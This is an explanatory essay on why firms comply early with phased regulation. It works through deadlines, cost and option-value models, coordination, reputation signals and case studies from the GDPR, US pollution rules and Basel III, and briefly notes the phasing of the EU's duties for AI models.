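# Why firms comply early with phased regulation, and what this predicts for frontier AI law

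## How phased rules work and what counts as complying early

Phased regulation is law whose duties take effect after the law becomes final, either on one later date or in steps. Legislators have used it for data protection, website accessibility, car emissions, sugary drinks and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The delay lets firms choose when to comply. Some meet a new duty months or years early, many do so in the last few weeks, and many miss the deadline.

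It is not obvious why any firm would comply early, since complying costs money, the law does not yet require it, and the rule may still change. Governments are now phasing in duties for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. What these companies will do before each duty takes effect depends on which explanation of early compliance is correct.

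### The dates in a law's life

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, followed the usual sequence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 25 January 2012, according to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2012/0011/COD*, the official log of the bill. After four years of bargaining, the European Parliament approved the final text on 14 April 2016. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 27 April, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 4 May. A law is enacted when it becomes final, which for the GDPR was in April 2016.

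The regulation entered into force on 24 May 2016, the twentieth day after publication. It was then part of EU law and public bodies could begin work under it, but firms did not have to meet its duties until the application date, when those duties became legally binding. The regulation's closing article, which Luxembourg's data protection authority, CNPD (2016), reproduces, set that date at 25 May 2018. A firm that followed the news therefore had more than six years' warning, and had the final text for about two of those years.

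A phased law also has an enforcement date, from which an authority can penalise breaches. For the GDPR, this was the same as the application date, 25 May 2018. From then, the *General conditions for imposing administrative fines* on EUR-Lex allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for breaches of the law's basic principles.

California's consumer privacy act took effect on 1 January 2020, but enforcement began only on 1 July, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Issues Statement on Day One of CCPA Enforcement* (2020) confirmed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California Privacy Legislation* notes that conduct after 1 January could still lead to enforcement action once July came. A firm that fixed its website in March 2020 was therefore late, even though nobody could yet fine it. The gap is longer for the EU's duties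 for general-purpose AI models, which apply from August 2025, a year before the Commission's enforcement powers begin, according to EUbusiness.

Any of these dates can change until the day it arrives. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026, six days before the rules for many high-risk AI systems were due to apply, the EU postponed them by sixteen months.

### Kinds of timetable

The GDPR used a single date for everyone, with no lasting exception for old databases. Firms had two years to bring existing data processing into line (GDPR.eu, *Recital 171 Repeal of Directive 95/46/EC and transitional provisions*).

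Other laws tighten in steps. *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance* (Hasen, 2010) gives an example from tax law. Congress could end the tax exemption for municipal bond interest by taxing a fraction of the interest at first and larger fractions in later years. Emissions standards often work the same way, with each step covering more of the fleet or setting a stricter target. Steps give an authority requirements to check before the final deadline, which a single deadline does not.

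A timetable can also give small firms a later date, usually because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A legal review or a new software system costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one, and the small firm has fewer sales to spread the cost over.

Finally, a law can exempt what already exists, which lawyers call grandfathering. In the bond example, Congress would tax the interest only on bonds issued after enactment. Some exemptions are temporary. For example, AI models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Either kind of exemption rewards a firm for getting the old product out before the cut-off, so it can encourage the opposite of early compliance.

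### Why legislators wait

Governments usually justify phasing in rules by saying that firms need time to adapt. Article 2.12 of the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members to leave a reasonable interval between publishing a technical regulation and bringing it into force, so that foreign producers can change their products or methods. There is an exception for urgent problems of safety, health, environmental protection or national security. Ministers agreed in 2001 that "reasonable" normally means at least six months, and the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) record a later call for a longer interval where possible.

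Governments also need time. EUR-Lex's *Joint Practical Guide*, the EU's manual for people who draft its laws, mentions the need to set up new bodies and to adopt detailed measures on which those bodies must first give an opinion. The guide makes an exception for regulations that fix import duties, which take effect on the day of publication or the next working day to avoid speculation. EU drafters know that notice changes behaviour, and they withhold it where they expect the change to be harmful.

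Efficiency can also justify leniency toward existing conduct. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, reasons that adjustment is costly and that a firm which obeyed the old rule already delivers part of the benefit, so moving it to the new rule adds only the rest. If that gain is small and adjustment is expensive, it may be better to let the firm keep following the old rule. A distant date or an exemption can also weaken political opposition from those who stand to lose. Hasen cites Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato's argument that requiring grandfathering helps Congress insulate itself from groups that lobby to keep the old law.

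Many economists of law think such relief is a mistake. Hasen dates the shift to this view to 1977, when Michael Graetz argued that investors should treat a change in the law like any other business risk. They will plan for a change if they expect to bear the loss themselves, and the expectation of relief weakens that incentive. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) gives the example of an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years. If a tax rule changes after the first year, the new rule affects twenty-nine years of returns even though it applies only to the future. Kaplow adds that an investment's value can change whenever the probability of reform changes, whether or not anything passes. So a firm with long-lived assets has a reason to respond to a mere proposal.

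Hasen is not persuaded that legal change is comparable to market or natural risk, and defends people's reliance on existing law. That dispute is about what legislators should do, but part of it helps predict what firms will do. A firm's preparation should depend on the relief it expects, and firms learn to expect delay from a legislature that often grants it.

### What counts as early

Early compliance means meeting a legal duty after the law is enacted but before the duty applies. For example, the GDPR requires an American online retailer with European customers to get proper consent for some uses of their data. If the retailer rewrote its consent forms to meet this duty in 2017, it complied early. If it had done so in 2013, while the text was still being negotiated, that would have been anticipatory compliance, which means changing conduct to fit a rule that is only proposed or expected.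 Anticipatory compliance is riskier because the final rule may differ or never be adopted.

Suppose that in 2019 the retailer gives its American customers the same rights as its European ones. This is over-compliance, which means doing more than a duty already in force requires. Firms may over-comply for reasons similar to those for complying early, but over-compliance is not evidence about when firms start to comply.

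A firm may also have met the standard all along. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive with related duties, and consent collected under the directive stayed valid if the way it was collected met the GDPR's conditions. A retailer whose consent forms had met those conditions since 2010 did not need to change them. A 2017 survey would still count that retailer as ready, and so would overstate how many firms had changed their practices because of the law.

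A firm complies symbolically when it adopts the documents and procedures a rule requires without changing the conduct the rule targets. The retailer, for example, might publish a new privacy notice and appoint a data protection officer while gathering the same data as before. Symbolic compliance can happen early, on time or late, and outsiders can easily mistake it for substantive compliance because they mostly see documents.

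### How researchers detect early action

The standard method for measuring a law's effect is difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change over time among firms the law covers and subtract the change among similar firms it does not cover. This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups alike, such as a recession. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the law and that the covered firms did not react before it applied. Early compliance violates the second assumption by definition.

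The remedy is to look at three periods instead of two. In a hypothetical case, a law requires firms to halve their emissions of a pollutant. Two in five firms do so as soon as the government announces the law, and the rest wait for the application date.

| Period | Average emissions, covered firms | Average emissions, other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 100 | 100 |
| Between announcement and application | 80 | 100 |
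| After application | 50 | 100 |

The law cut emissions by 50 units. A study that takes the middle row as its "before" period reports a cut of only 30, from 80 to 50, because its baseline already includes the early compliers' cuts. Gong (2022), in *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior*, gives a general formula for this error, which is the share of covered units that react early multiplied by their average early response. Here that is 0.4 times 50, or 20 units of emissions.

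The middle row does not show which firms cut their emissions. The average would also be 80 if every firm had cut its emissions by a fifth, which would suggest very different motives. Telling the two cases apart requires data on individual firms.

A late-starting study can also overstate a rule's effect. If firms respond to the announcement with a pre-buy, a rush to buy or sell the old product just before the new standard applies, average emissions might rise to 110 in the middle period. The study would then find a cut of 60. Gong's own application could involve the same kind of error. It examines how a programme that paid teachers near retirement to leave early affected their pupils' results. Teachers who expected the programme may have made less effort before it began, which would lower the earlier results and make the programme look more effective than it was. Gong calculates that the usual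 estimate could overstate the effect by 30% in the worst case.

Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug scheme for older people, started two years after it was announced, so patients could put off purchases until they were covered. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, finds that allowing for this makes the evidence that the scheme raised drug spending less robust. The conclusion still holds as long as unrelated factors did not make spending by older and younger people diverge afterwards by more than the largest divergence seen before.

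The natural fix is to start the "before" period earlier, but the two groups must then have stayed parallel through the whole wait. For the GDPR, that wait arguably began with the proposal in January 2012, and much else happened to the data business in those years. Firms with a later compliance date are an imperfect comparison group because they know their date is coming and may start early themselves, which shrinks the measured gap.

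Early compliance is hard to identify if the covered firms were already improving faster than other firms for reasons unrelated to the rule. Fenaroli, following Malani and Reif, treats this existing trend and early compliance as observationally equivalent, so outcome data alone cannot distinguish them. A sharp break in the trend when the rule is announced helps, as does any available dated evidence of what firms knew and planned.

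### The rival explanations

There are four competing explanations for early compliance. The simplest is cost. A firm moves early when preparing gradually is cheaper than rushing, or when the change fits a redesign it had already planned, and otherwise it waits. The second is coordination. When a firm's suppliers, customers or rivals have to work to the same standard, the value of moving early depends on who else moves. The third is reputation. A firm may want buyers, investors or regulators to trust it, but complying early helps only if they can see what it did. The fourth is political influence. A firm may comply early to shape the detailed rules, burden slower competitors, or persuade legislators that they don't need to go further.

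Sceptics doubt that there is much to explain. They argue that early compliance is rare, and that most firms that appear to comply early either met the rule before anyone proposed it or changed little besides their paperwork.

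## The cost explanation for complying early or waiting

According to the cost explanation, complying with a new rule is an investment like any other, and a firm makes it when it is cheapest.

Waiting can make compliance more expensive. An appliance maker that redesigns its products every five years can add a new safety feature cheaply during a redesign. If it waits until after that redesign, it may have to change a finished design before the deadline. Specialists who understand a new rule are scarce, and they can charge more once every firm wants them in the same few months. Rushed work also leads to overtime and mistakes.

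Economists call the expense of changing how a firm operates an adjustment cost, and they often assume that it rises faster than the pace of change. Suppose a firm's monthly cost grows with the square of the work it does that month. Working at twice the pace then costs four times as much per month for half as many months, so the whole job costs twice as much. The firm therefore saves money by starting early and spreading the work out until the deadline. This gives it no reason to finish early, so an outsider who checked halfway to the deadline would find that it did not yet comply.

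Some work cannot go faster, however much a firm spends. Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* models projects that have a maximum rate of construction and earn nothing until they are complete. If a pollution filter takes three years to build and install, a firm that starts two years before the deadline will miss it.

Other considerations favour waiting. A firm can earn a return on money it has not yet spent. Equipment and software often get cheaper, and late buyers can learn from the mistakes of early ones. A court may also strike the rule down, legislators may postpone it, or a new government may drop it. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) describes how federal agencies stopped and then turned to the other party's priorities when the US presidency changed hands in January 2025.

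### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a firm can comply now for $10 million. If it waits two years, until just before the deadline, rushing the work will cost 30% more, or $13 million. The firm discounts future spending at 8% a year, so it treats $1.08 next year as equal to $1 today. The present value of $13 million in two years is therefore 13 / 1.08², or $11.1 million. If the rule is certain to apply, complying now saves the firm $1.1 million.

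If the rule has only a 67% chance of surviving, the expected cost of waiting is 0.67 × 13 / 1.08², or $7.5 million, because a firm that waits pays only if the rule survives. Complying now still costs $10 million, because the firm spends the money before it knows whether the rule will survive. To justify acting early, compliance would have to bring other benefits worth about $2.5 million, or roughly $1.3 million a year, perhaps through extra sales or cheaper insurance.

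| Case | Comply now ($ million) | Wait two years ($ million, expected present value) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule certain, rushed work costs 30% more | 10.0 | 11.1 | Comply now |
| Rule has a 67% chance, rushed work costs 30% more | 10.0 | 7.5 | Wait |
| Rule certain, no extra cost for rushing | 10.0 | 8.6 | Wait |
| Rule certain, rushing costs 30% more, but the technology gets 10% cheaper each year | 10.0 | 9.0 | Wait |

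Complying now is cheaper than waiting when p × (1 + r) is greater than (1 + d)², where p is the rule's chance of surviving, r is the extra cost of rushing later (as a fraction of the normal cost) and d is the discount rate. On cost alone, a firm facing the 30% rush premium should comply early only if it thinks the rule has at least a 90% chance of surviving. At a 67% chance, rushing would have to add more than 74% to the cost for early compliance to be cheaper.

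The model assumes that early spending is worthless if the rule fails. This overstates the loss if a firm can resell the equipment or would have wanted the change anyway. The model also assumes that the firm will know whether the rule survives before having to start work. A firm whose work takes the full two years must either start while the rule is in doubt or risk being late.

Most rules also require several changes, and a firm can time each one separately. Suppose the $10 million consists of $2 million of specialist work, whose price will double in two years, and $8 million of equipment, whose price will rise by 12.5%. The total after two years is still $13 million. At a 67% chance of survival, the expected cost of waiting is $2.3 million for the specialist work, against $2 million today, and $5.2 million for the equipment, against $8 million today. The cheapest plan is therefore to do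 the specialist work now and delay the equipment.

### The value of being able to cancel

In the uncertain case, waiting is cheaper because the firm can drop the work if the rule fails. Committing today to do the work in two years, even if the rule fails, would cost $11.1 million in present value, against $7.5 million if the firm keeps the right to cancel. A firm that complies now gives up that right, which is worth more than $3.5 million. Economists call this benefit the option value of delay, an idea that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out at length in the 1990s.

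In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) studied when a firm should invest in a project that it cannot undo and whose costs and benefits both fluctuate at random. They showed that the usual advice to invest whenever benefits exceed costs leaves out the value of waiting. In their simulations, under reasonable assumptions, it could be best to wait until benefits were twice the costs.

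That figure does not apply directly to regulation. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017) points out that a firm facing a new policy usually has to judge the chance that a fixed rule will take effect, which is a different kind of risk from a price that drifts up and down. Uncertainty about a rule also does not always cause delay. In the model above, a firm that gives the rule a 95% chance of taking effect should comply now, even though there is a 5% chance that it will have spent $10 million on a rule that never applied.

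### Power plants and uncertain pollution rules

Dorsey studies a US air pollution rule that was less certain to apply to some power plants than to others. In May 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would tighten limits on sulphur dioxide from power plants in 28 eastern states from January 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the area, argued in court that the rule should not cover them. Plants there waited until December 2008 for the final ruling, which excused Minnesota but not Florida or Texas.

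A coal plant could meet the limits by installing a scrubber, an expensive device that removes sulphur from exhaust gas. It could also buy lower-sulphur coal or extra emission permits, and could stop buying them at any time. Dorsey found that plants in the three states were less likely than other plants under the rule to install scrubbers, and more likely to rely on cleaner coal and permits. After the ruling, plants in Florida and Texas became relatively more likely to install scrubbers. In the published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), Dorsey calculates that plants facing more uncertainty about the rule cut pollution by 13% less on average, and that delaying efficient investments added $124 million to compliance costs.

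The three states chose to sue, so their plants might have behaved differently even without the lawsuit. But Dorsey got similar results from companies that ran plants both in those states and elsewhere under the rule, and found no systematic difference in how the plants had responded to earlier pollution policies. Other lawsuits also threatened the whole rule. If companies took that threat equally seriously for all their plants, it would not distort the comparison, though Dorsey concedes that nobody can rule out a distortion. The study is good evidence on early compliance because the EPA had already issued the rule and companies were deciding what to do before it applied.

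The design of the rule also gave plants a financial reason to cut emissions early. Plants already needed one permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide. From 2010 eastern plants would need two, but a permit from 2009 or earlier would still cover a full ton. A plant that cut its emissions in 2007 could therefore save its spare permits, a practice called banking, and use or sell them under the stricter limits. Permit prices rose as soon as the EPA announced the rule, and the plants it covered cut their emissions by more than half before the new limits applied. Some of that reduction might have happened without the rule.

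A later EPA rule, on mercury and other toxic emissions, was in doubt for longer. The agency issued it in 2012, with enforcement due in 2016, and opponents took their challenge to the Supreme Court. In *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022) used coal plant owners' decisions to install controls, close or keep running to infer how likely the owners thought enforcement was. The researchers estimate that this perceived probability fell to 43%. In the illustration above, that probability would cut the expected cost of waiting to $4.8 million, less than half the cost of complying now.

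They also estimate that settling the matter early would have raised profits by $1.39 billion but increased the cost of pollution by $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion. If plant closures had been unlikely, early certainty would have reduced pollution instead. So the effect of uncertainty depends on what a firm can do besides comply. The 43% figure is weaker evidence for the cost explanation than Dorsey's comparison, because the method assumes that owners weigh costs against odds and then finds the beliefs that fit.

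### How firms respond to proposed rules

Much of the research on anticipation has looked at one rule at a time, such as the Basel III proposals for banks. *Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) examines almost all US federal rulemaking. Its main source is the Unified Agenda, a government list of pending rules published twice a year, which makes it possible to trace each proposal since 1995 from its first announcement to its end. The 2024 version covers 42,934 proposals, up from about 41,000 in the 2023 draft.

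Of the proposals that had reached an outcome, agencies finalized 67% and withdrew 30%, and the remaining 3% had mixed results. The finalized proposals took 21 months on average, though half took a year or less. The withdrawn ones took about 41 months. A firm that waits to see whether a proposal will be withdrawn may therefore wait years.

The 67% in the worked example comes from this study, but it is an average across very different rules. The agencies with the most proposals include those that manage fisheries, taxes and wildlife, and the odds for a bitterly contested rule could be much worse. The 67% is also the chance that a proposal becomes final, and a rule that is already final should have better odds. The figure therefore applies more to anticipatory compliance than to early compliance.

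To find out which proposals mattered to which firm, the researchers used a program that groups words that tend to appear together. It sorted the text of the proposals into 100 topics, such as securities or food labelling, and estimated what fraction of each proposal was about each topic. The researchers added up these fractions to get the number of pending proposals on each topic. The program then measured how much of each firm's quarterly conference call with investors fell under each topic. To calculate a firm's exposure, the researchers multiplied each topic's share of the call by the number of pending proposals on that topic, then added up the results for all 100 topics.

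Suppose there were only two topics, with 40 pending proposals on banking and 10 on aviation. A bank that spent 90% of its call on banking and 10% on aviation would score 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10, or 37. An airline with the opposite split would score 13.

This method doesn't depend on firms mentioning regulation, which many avoid, but it is rough. Firms use these calls to discuss their finances, so in about half of the calls the leading topic was credit and income taxes. The measure may partly reflect how a firm talks about money.

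The researchers then used quarterly data from 2008 to 2021 to check whether a firm's accounts changed after its exposure rose. They compared each firm with itself over time, removed industry trends, and accounted for the firm's size, its debts and the regulation it already faced. They also estimated each proposal's chance of becoming final from its agency, year, importance and length. The table shows how accounts changed after exposure rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of a typical difference between firms.

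| Outcome, as a percentage of the firm's total assets | All proposals | Proposals likelier to become final | Proposals less likely to become final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of goods sold | +0.31 | +0.70 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Sales, general and administrative costs | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Net income | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.13 (not significant) |

These changes are modest. Cost of goods sold averaged about 13% of assets, so a rise of 0.31 points is an increase of about 2.5%. The contrast between likely and unlikely proposals fits the cost explanation, since firms have more reason to prepare for rules they expect. The contrast is clearest for cost of goods sold. For net income, the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be chance. As a check, the 2023 draft also reports that proposals agencies had cancelled had no significant effect on costs.

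Capital investment, by contrast, fell by about 0.09% of assets, or roughly 4% of its usual level. Nearly all of the fall came from proposals that were unlike the agency's normal work, and firms would have found the outcome and content of these proposals hardest to predict. Firms' cash holdings also rose by about 0.4% of assets, according to Chang and colleagues' conference slides. Option-value theory predicts this pattern of holding cash and putting off large projects.

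Costs rose most, relative to size, at small firms. Cost of goods sold rose by 0.44% of assets among the smallest fifth of firms in each industry and did not change significantly among the largest fifth. The researchers attribute this to the fixed costs of complying. The figures measure cost relative to size, not progress towards compliance, so they do not show that small firms prepare sooner.

Exposed firms showed little sign of extra lobbying. The abstract of the 2023 draft reported that they spent more on it, but the increase was not statistically significant. In the 2024 version, firms that were already lobbying spent about $98,000 less a year on it when their exposure rose. The researchers attribute this to lower returns from lobbying when a firm has many proposals to fight at once.

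The cause of these changes is harder to establish. A struggling firm's costs might rise while it also attracts regulators' attention, which would produce the same pattern. Chang and colleagues control for many such differences but acknowledge that agencies do not choose which firms to target at random. Higher costs also do not prove that firms were complying. The 2023 draft found some signs of extra hiring, higher wages and more research spending, but only in a small part of the sample. Firms could have spent the money on lawyers to track the proposals, and company accounts cannot show whether any firm was already meeting a future duty.

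I think the study is evidence that firms react to rules before they are final, but much weaker evidence that they comply with them.

### What the cost explanation predicts

If cost determines when firms comply, they should start early when the work takes a long time and the rule looks certain. When the rule is in doubt, they should begin with steps that are cheap or easy to reverse, as the power plants did when they bought cleaner coal. When the work is quick and rushing it adds little cost, most firms should comply just before the deadline. Firms should also change their plans soon after any news that makes the rule more or less likely to take effect.

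The same reasoning can explain why some firms miss the deadline. Suppose a firm expects a 10% chance of a $20 million fine. Its expected penalty is $2 million, far below the $10 million cost of complying, so on cost alone it would ignore the rule.

The cost explanation is hard to test because it can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. Outsiders rarely know how much a firm would pay to rush or how likely it thinks the rule is to take effect, and some combination of the two can justify nearly any date. To test the explanation fairly, researchers need either costs they can measure separately or an event like the Clean Air Interstate Rule lawsuit, which changed the odds for some plants and not for others.

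The cost explanation is weakest for public pledges to comply early. A pledge does not make compliance any cheaper, and it makes the work harder to abandon if the rule fails, so the firm loses some of the value of being able to cancel. A firm that cared only about the cost of compliance would start early when that saved money, but would have no reason to announce it.

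## Coordination and reputation as reasons to comply early

Unlike cost, coordination and reputation can give a firm a reason to announce that it will comply early, because they make the benefit of moving early depend on other people.

### Adopting a shared standard

Suppose firms in an industry could switch to a common format for exchanging customer records. Adopting it costs a firm 6. The format is useless unless other firms use it too, so the benefit is 10 times the share of other firms that adopt it.

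| Share of other firms that adopt | Benefit of adopting | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −6 |
| 50% | 5 | −1 |
| 60% | 6 | 0 |
| 70% | 7 | +1 |
| 100% | 10 | +4 |

A firm should adopt only if it expects more than 60% of the others to do so. This creates two stable outcomes. One is that no firm adopts, because the first to do so would lose 6. The other is that every firm adopts, because each gains 4 and would miss that gain by staying out. Adoption could also settle at exactly 60%, but if a few firms changed their minds, the rest would all move toward adopting or not adopting. Every firm prefers full adoption, yet the industry can stay at zero for years because each firm expects the others not to adopt.

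A law can change what firms expect each other to do. Suppose legislators enact a duty to use the format from a certain date, and a firm that ignores it can expect to pay a penalty of 2. Adoption is now worthwhile if more than 40% of the others adopt. Firms that expected about half of the others to adopt would not have adopted without the law, but now have reason to. Each firm can see that the others will reason the same way, so the share of firms they expect to adopt rises towards 100%. With a penalty above 6, adoption would be worthwhile whatever the others did. Even a duty without penalties might work, since the date gives everyone the same obvious moment to switch. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a focal point, a choice people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it.

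The deadline makes it likely that firms will adopt, but each firm still has to decide when. Suppose full adoption earns each firm 0.8 a year for ever, which is worth 10 today at the 8% discount rate used earlier. A firm that adopts a year before the deadline loses 0.48 in interest on the 6 that adoption costs. It gains 0.8 times the share of other firms that have also moved early, so moving early pays only if more than 60% of them do. The waiting period is therefore a coordination game of its own, in which firms can settle on moving early together or on all waiting for the deadline, which is easier to coordinate on because the law names it.

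An industry can still move early if enough firms have their own reasons to do so. If 65% of firms will adopt a year ahead because it suits their redesign schedules, the other 35% gain by joining them, but if only 35% will, the rest do better to wait. If coordination drives early compliance, then, whole industries or supply chains should move together. If firms instead comply early one by one, differences in cost are a more likely cause.

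### Pressure along the supply chain

One large customer's actions can matter more to a firm than those of a hundred rivals. Under the GDPR, a shop that pays another company to send its newsletters remains responsible for its customers' data. Article 28 requires a contract in which the mailing company accepts duties such as keeping the data secure and deleting or returning it when the work ends. The shop needed that contract in place by 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply.

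The mailing company cannot honestly sign until its systems can do what the contract requires. If it serves 500 shops, its real deadline is the day an important one first insists on the clause, perhaps when a contract comes up for renewal in 2017. If it stores the data on another company's servers, it must pass the same duties on to that company, which has to be ready even earlier.

Cloud companies supply many such chains. Microsoft (2018) said that more than 1,600 of its engineers had worked on GDPR projects, and it offered business customers compliance tools backed by contractual commitments. It also told them that most companies would find it cheaper to keep their data in its cloud. For such a supplier, preparing early is partly a way to win customers from unprepared competitors.

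These contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to count how many suppliers moved early because of them, or how many signed without changing anything. Shared suppliers can also slow firms down. In 2003 and 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shortened filing deadlines for larger companies while other new rules added to their audit work. Auditors were short of staff, so they had to choose which clients to serve first. *Unexpected Consequences* reports that smaller companies not covered by the new rules were harmed if their auditor had many clients that were covered.

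### One product for every market

A company may also find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to the rest of the world through companies' own choices. A company must follow EU rules to sell in Europe. If making one product is cheaper than making several, it will follow the strictest rules in all its markets, and those are often the EU's.

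Whether the company runs one system or two depends on what it would lose by treating everyone alike. Suppose it has 7 million customers outside the EU, and keeping a separate system for them costs $5 million a year. If giving them European privacy rights costs 50 cents each, or $3.5 million, one system is cheaper. If it costs $2 each, or $14 million, perhaps in lost advertising, the company will keep two systems.

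Companies made different choices about the GDPR. On 21 May 2018, four days before the law applied, Microsoft promised to extend its core rights to consumer customers worldwide, letting them find out what data the company held about them, correct it, delete it or take it elsewhere. Other companies limited these options to people in the EU, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide* (2018). Facebook said it was offering the same settings and controls everywhere but did not promise the rights themselves. It depended on targeted advertising, so it probably had more to lose.

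People outside Europe used the tools. Microsoft (2018) reported that about 2 million Americans visited its privacy dashboard between May and September 2018, more than from any other country.

This was over-compliance for customers outside the EU, but over-compliance can become early compliance when another government passes a similar law. California enacted its consumer privacy act in June 2018, a month after Microsoft's promise, and the act took effect in January 2020. Microsoft's Californian customers therefore had rights to see and delete their data about eighteen months before state law required it. In November 2019 Microsoft promised to honour the act's rights throughout the United States.

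It is hard to say how much of this came from the convenience of having one system. In its May 2018 announcement, Microsoft also described privacy as the foundation of trust and said it had been calling for a US privacy law since 2005. Reputation or politics alone could explain the decision. Separating these motives would require knowing what a second system would have cost, which companies rarely publish.

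### Peer pressure over earnings announcements

The clearest evidence that firms move early because others do comes from financial reporting. American listed companies must file quarterly reports, and the SEC gives more time to those with a small public float, which is the market value of the shares that insiders do not hold. Penn State's *Peer effects may influence early disclosures for businesses* sets out the deadlines.

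| Public float | Days to file a quarterly report | Days to file an annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | 45 | 90 |
| Above $75 million | 40 | 60 or 75 |

Truong (2023), in *Peer Effects and Disclosure Timing*, used the $75 million threshold to test whether firms announce their earnings earlier because their rivals do. Rivals that announce early together may all have had a good quarter, so the pattern alone would prove little. A company with a float of $76 million is much like one with $74 million, but it has five fewer days to file its quarterly report. That shorter deadline has nothing to do with how its rivals are doing, so if they also announce earlier, the company's timing is the likely cause. The study covered all listed US firms from 2007 to 2016 and treated those with the same three-digit industry code as peers.

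When a peer announced early, the other firms in its industry tended to do the same. According to Truong, early announcers draw the attention of investors and the press, and the rest hurry to get it back. This raised accounting costs for small companies, even though the SEC had given them longer deadlines to spare them that expense. Truong suggests that regulators could start with weaker rules, because pressure on some firms spreads to others. If that holds for new laws, a duty that binds only the largest firms at first should also lead smaller ones to comply early.

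This finding may not hold for a new law. Firms already know how to report their earnings, and the deadlines in this study differ by days or weeks, while a new law may give them years to comply. The pressure also differs from that in the coordination game, where everyone gains if everyone adopts. Investors have limited attention, so if every company announces a week sooner, each gets about as much attention as before and pays more for its audit.

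Rivals can also make a firm slower to disclose. *Do Firms Respond to Peer Disclosures?* examined 5,035 clinical trials that American drug companies ran between 2007 and 2014. A company was less likely to publish its results if rivals had already published theirs on the same medical condition, and the results it did publish were less likely to be on time. Trial results can help competitors, which gives a company a reason to hold them back. In *American Disclosure Options*, Back, Carlin and colleagues model another reason to delay, which is that a firm's share price may rise on good news from a similar company while it waits.

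Whether a rival's early move speeds a firm up therefore depends on what the firm loses by moving second. A firm that adopts a shared format late misses business, but when a new law is confusing, it can wait and copy whatever worked for others.

### When an early move is a signal

Reputation matters most when outsiders cannot directly see what they want to know. For instance, investors cannot easily tell whether a bank's loans are sound, so they look for actions that a weak bank would struggle to copy. Economists call such an action a signal. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value education even if it taught workers nothing useful.

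Suppose complying early costs a strong bank 2 and a weak bank 8, and that investors' better treatment of banks that comply early is worth 5 to either one. The strong bank gains 3 by complying early, and the weak bank would lose 3. Only strong banks comply early, so investors are right to trust the banks that do. If early compliance cost every bank 2, all of them would do it, and investors couldn't use it to tell which banks are strong.

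The reward can also be too large for early compliance to show investors which banks are strong. In a crisis, nervous investors might make early compliance worth 9, and then weak banks would comply early too. But the pressure to comply would remain, because a bank that still waited would seem to be in worse trouble than the rest.

A pledge is usually a poor signal of how careful a firm is, because a careless firm can make one just as easily. This is a problem for schemes such as the EU AI Pact, in which companies volunteer to start on AI duties early. A pledge is a better signal if somebody will check it and breaking it would seriously harm the firm. The promise is then believable because the firm has given up the freedom to cancel it.

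### Banks that met Basel III years early

Early compliance under investor pressure is best documented for Basel III, the bank safety standards that followed the 2007–09 financial crisis. The Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on the standards in 2010, and national authorities were to write them into their own rules.

The main standard concerns capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs its losses. Regulators divide a bank's common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, by its assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. Basel III required a minimum ratio of 4.5% by January 2015 and a further buffer of 2.5 percentage points by January 2019, making 7% in all. The largest global banks also faced a surcharge of 1 to 3.5 percentage points by 2019.

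Twice a year the Basel Committee calculated what banks' ratios would be if the final rules already applied in full. The table draws on its *Results of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2012*, its *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2014) and its figures for the end of 2014. The counts of banks for 2012 come from City A.M.'s *Biggest banks close capital hole by £83bn*. Large banks are international banks with more than €3 billion of top-quality capital.

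| Date | Average ratio, large banks | Large banks at 7% | Average ratio, smaller banks | Smaller banks at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | 9.2% | 90% | 8.6% | 82% |
| End of 2013 | 10.2% | 98% | 10.5% | 90% |
| End of 2014 | 11.1% | 100% | 12.3% | Not all |

By the end of 2014, four years before the deadline, every large bank in the sample had reached a capital ratio of 7% plus any surcharge it owed. Most had previously been below that level, and large banks averaged only 5.7% at the end of 2009 (Cohen, *How have banks adjusted to higher capital requirements?*, 2013). Their combined shortfall against the full target fell from €486 billion in June 2011 to €3.9 billion in June 2014 (Reuters, *Basel says top banks meet global capital rules in full*, 2015).

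Reuters attributed the rush to markets and some regulators, who wanted banks to comply early to restore investors' confidence. Officials had set a long timetable partly to keep banks from cutting their lending, and had foreseen that banks might comply early anyway. In December 2010, the Macroeconomic Assessment Group's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital* estimated that an eight-year transition would lower GDP by 0.22% at worst, and that the loss would be somewhat larger if banks finished in four years.

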